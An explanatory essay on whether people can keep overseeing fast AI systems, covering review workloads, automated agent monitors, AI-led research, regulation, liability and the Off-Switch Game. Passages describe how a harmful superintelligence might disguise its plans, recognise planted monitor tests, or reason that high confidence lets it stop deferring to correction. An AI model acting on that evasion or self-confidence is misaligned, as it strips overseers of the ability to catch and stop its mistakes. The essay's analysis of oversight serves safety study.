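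This example counts every mistake equally, which would be wrong for an AI that might be misaligned. Suppose wrongly rejecting a good decision does 1 unit of damage, and the one bad decision in 100 would do 1,000. Over the 100 decisions, the same reviewer does about 10 units of damage by rejecting good ones and prevents 500 on average, so the review is worthwhile even though it lowers overall accuracy. Catching half of the disasters would be difficult, however, because a superintelligence that intended harm would presumably make its plans look good.

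More recent studies have mostly measured whether AI helps people, rather than whether people help AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises controlled experiments in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster with AI, and a field study in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has more direct evidence of what people add. It estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Results ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

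People therefore still make a large difference in AI research, but that difference is shrinking quickly. If the pattern in the older experiments held for a superintelligence, requiring human approval would make its decisions less accurate on average, so the reasons for keeping people as decision-makers would have to be legitimacy, responsibility and the risk of misalignment. Those experiments used much weaker systems, so we can't use them to estimate how much accuracy would be lost.

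### How much can people check?

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their output with AI. He and colleagues studied 802 of the developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they take effect. The average developer's monthly total rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

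The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

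When the load doubled, the number of careful reviews per person hardly changed. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Together, the figures imply that the number of changes no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Perhaps the AI reviewers did the job well enough. But He and colleagues warn that their measures don't cover security incidents or whether the code will be hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools.

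AI-written work can also take longer to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

Reviewers could use AI to keep up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers already used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 25% used it to decide which changes to focus on. The results don't support the idea that this solves the volume problem. But they are correlations, and interviews suggest that teams turn to AI review because they already have too much to check.

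Anthropic's agents show that AI can produce work much faster than people can review it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August 2026, and its monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. That is about 32 million decisions a day, or roughly 1,075 per agent. A person who spends a minute on each decision can check 480 in an eight-hour day, less than half of what one agent produces.

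| What people check | Items a day | Time for each | Reviewers needed every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 32 million | 1 minute | 67,000 |
| Every decision, at a glance | 32 million | 5 seconds | 5,600 |
| A random 1% of decisions | 320,000 | 1 minute | 670 |
| Decisions that an automatic monitor blocks | 690 | 1 minute | 2 |

Anthropic relies mainly on automatic monitoring. One system screens every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. Another checks records of completed work and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person each week, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. One full-time employee could spend 48 minutes on each.

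This arrangement works only as well as the machines that choose the 50 cases. Suppose that 1,000 of the month's billion decisions were harmful and the monitors caught 99% of them. The other 10 would remain among the billion. A person checking 480 randomly chosen decisions a day would need more than 800 working years, on average, to find one.

People could do more good by testing the monitors, and they wouldn't have to be as fast as the agents to do it. They could plant 1,000 actions they knew to be harmful and count how many got through, which would give them a rough error rate within days. But a superintelligence might recognise the planted actions, or find ways to do harm that nobody had thought to test for.

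### Who makes the decisions in AI research?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. According to Anthropic's index, released in September 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that a task counts if Claude can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, AI at least does large parts under close human direction.

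In work that Claude leads, staff still set the goal and can stop the work, but Claude makes most of the choices in between. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the research that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders would need to check its estimate that Claude leads 26% of it.

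OpenAI described a similar division of labour in September. People there set research priorities, assess results and decide which models to release, while agents rarely do high-level planning, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI's later report still calls people "a core part" of the process.

People can run short of time to supervise AI agents properly long before they stop supervising them altogether. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that by August, agents in Anthropic's research teams were working 19 hours for every hour worked by the people directing them. If it takes three minutes to check an hour of an agent's work, checking everything would take 57 minutes of every hour, leaving the researchers three minutes to decide what the agents should do next.

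METR spent 11 weeks examining data at Anthropic and published its findings in November. It estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI use. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mostly as an assistant. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

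Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that faster progress leaves less time to check that each model is safe before it helps to build the next one. Suppose a company trains a new model every six months and tests each one for two months. If the pace doubles but testing still takes two months, it fills two-thirds of the time between models instead of one-third.

### The slowest step

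As AI speeds up other steps in a process, the steps done by people account for more of the delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint on Anthropic's work by mid-2026. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part becomes the limit.

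For example, suppose a change to a program takes nine days to write and one day to review. Dropping the review would save only 10% of the time. If AI then writes the change 100 times faster, the work takes 1.09 days, and dropping the review would save 92% of the time. A company that keeps its reviewers would take 12 times as long as a rival that doesn't. Its managers may believe in human review and still feel they have to drop it.

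Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, expects public institutions to behave similarly, treating human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypassing it. People would then get less practice at making decisions, which would make the next decision easier to hand over. Eventually, officials may keep their formal powers but no longer understand the systems well enough to challenge them.

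In Sahoo's simulations, the point of no return comes after 15 to 20 years without countermeasures, and after 25 to 35 years with the usual ones, such as procedures for contesting a decision. These estimates come from a model rather than from observed institutions, so they deserve little weight. But there is some evidence that people are already getting fewer chances to learn. At Anthropic, junior staff have fallen from 27% to 9% of new technical employees. If companies stop training beginners, they may eventually run out of people who can review an expert's work, or an AI's.

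### What could keep people involved?

A law can protect human review from competition by requiring it of every company. Planes can fly themselves for most of a journey, but regulators still require two pilots on large passenger flights, so no airline can undercut the others by employing only one.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, overrule it and stop it. Lawmakers have postponed this requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. The rule doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision, which makes it more workable for fast systems. But it's hard to see how anyone could fully understand the limits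 of a superintelligence.

California's 2026 ban on firing people by AI alone keeps a human involved in one kind of decision. How much it protects employees depends on what that human does. A manager who had to confirm 200 dismissals in an hour would have 18 seconds for each. For managers to really make the decision, employers would also have to give them enough time and information, and not punish them for disagreeing with the AI.

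Making companies liable for their AI's mistakes gives them a reason to keep human reviewers while leaving them to decide how to work. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 decisions, each mistake leads to $50,000 in damages, and a reviewer who costs $20 per decision catches half of them. Review saves an average of $25 per decision, which is more than it costs. If the AI becomes ten times as reliable, review saves only $2.50 and the company drops it. Liability therefore protects human jobs only while reviewers save more in damages than they cost. It also works badly for disasters, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

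Rival companies could also agree to keep a slow step that none of them would keep alone. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both called for a slower pace in September 2026. Amodei wanted government regulation, while Altman argued that companies could set a safe pace themselves. President Trump rejected the idea of new rules.

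Any such agreement would need inspectors. They could check a company's records to see whether somebody had approved a training run and how long that person had to consider it, but not how well that person understood it. Requiring human approval would be more practical for a few large decisions than for a billion small ones. A panel could decide on about 25 training runs or model releases a year if it spent two weeks on each. Sahoo similarly proposes reserving the most important public decisions for human deliberation and accepting the delay, partly so that people don't lose the ability to make such decisions.

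### An AI that wants correction

These measures all assume that people can make companies, and the AI itself, comply. If nobody could stop a superintelligence, people could correct it only if it wanted them to. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues show when it might want this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). They model a robot that wants what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

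Suppose a robot's plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth -10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the person knows whether the plan is good or harmful, waiting for their decision is worth 6 on average, because they will stop a harmful plan. The robot then has its own reason not to disable its off switch.

Real people make mistakes. Let p be the chance that the plan is good, and e the chance that the person decides wrongly, whether the plan is good or bad. With these payoffs, going ahead is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). When the plan is more likely to be good than bad, the robot does better to wait only if

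e < 1 − p

At p = 0.6, the AI defers to anyone who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but at p = 0.99 that threshold falls to 1%. The better an AI thinks it understands people, the less reason it has to listen to them. This is harmless if its confidence is justified, but people need the off switch most when the AI is confidently wrong.

Developers could instead try to build an AI that accepts correction even when it is sure it is right. It would need to keep accepting correction as it became more capable, and to build any new systems to do the same. Nobody has shown how to guarantee this in a system much more capable than its makers.

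### Would people have decades to adapt?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to remain in charge for the foreseeable future. He argued this in a July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He thinks AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. But he argues that a new capability changes the economy only after companies have turned it into products, people have learned to use them, and organisations have restructured around them. He expects this last stage to take decades and says it has hardly begun, even in software.

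Narayanan's main example is the electric factory. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came only after about 40 years, when they rearranged factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers. He likewise doubts that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for employees. He advises people to develop judgement and other skills that complement AI, and he hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and machines working together.

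This is a good argument about AI that existing organisations have to fit into their work. But a superintelligence, unlike electricity, could design a company around itself from the first day and compete with older companies without waiting for them to adapt. The software company that He and colleagues studied offers a small hint of this. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in newer parts of the code, but by only about 12% in older parts, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

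Narayanan allows for part of this objection. He limits his forecast to the period before some break with past trends, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, and he argues that no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Robots and power stations take time to build, which supports his argument for physical jobs. That delay gives less protection to people whose job is to decide, because an AI needs no robot to approve a loan or choose an experiment. At He and colleagues' company, within months of the order to double output, AI was reviewing more changes than people were.

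Narayanan also warns researchers against simply accepting that AI will do much of their work, and urges them to set clear boundaries. That advice doesn't depend on his estimate of decades being right. A company can bring back human review fairly easily while it still employs people who know how to do it, but this becomes much harder once they leave.
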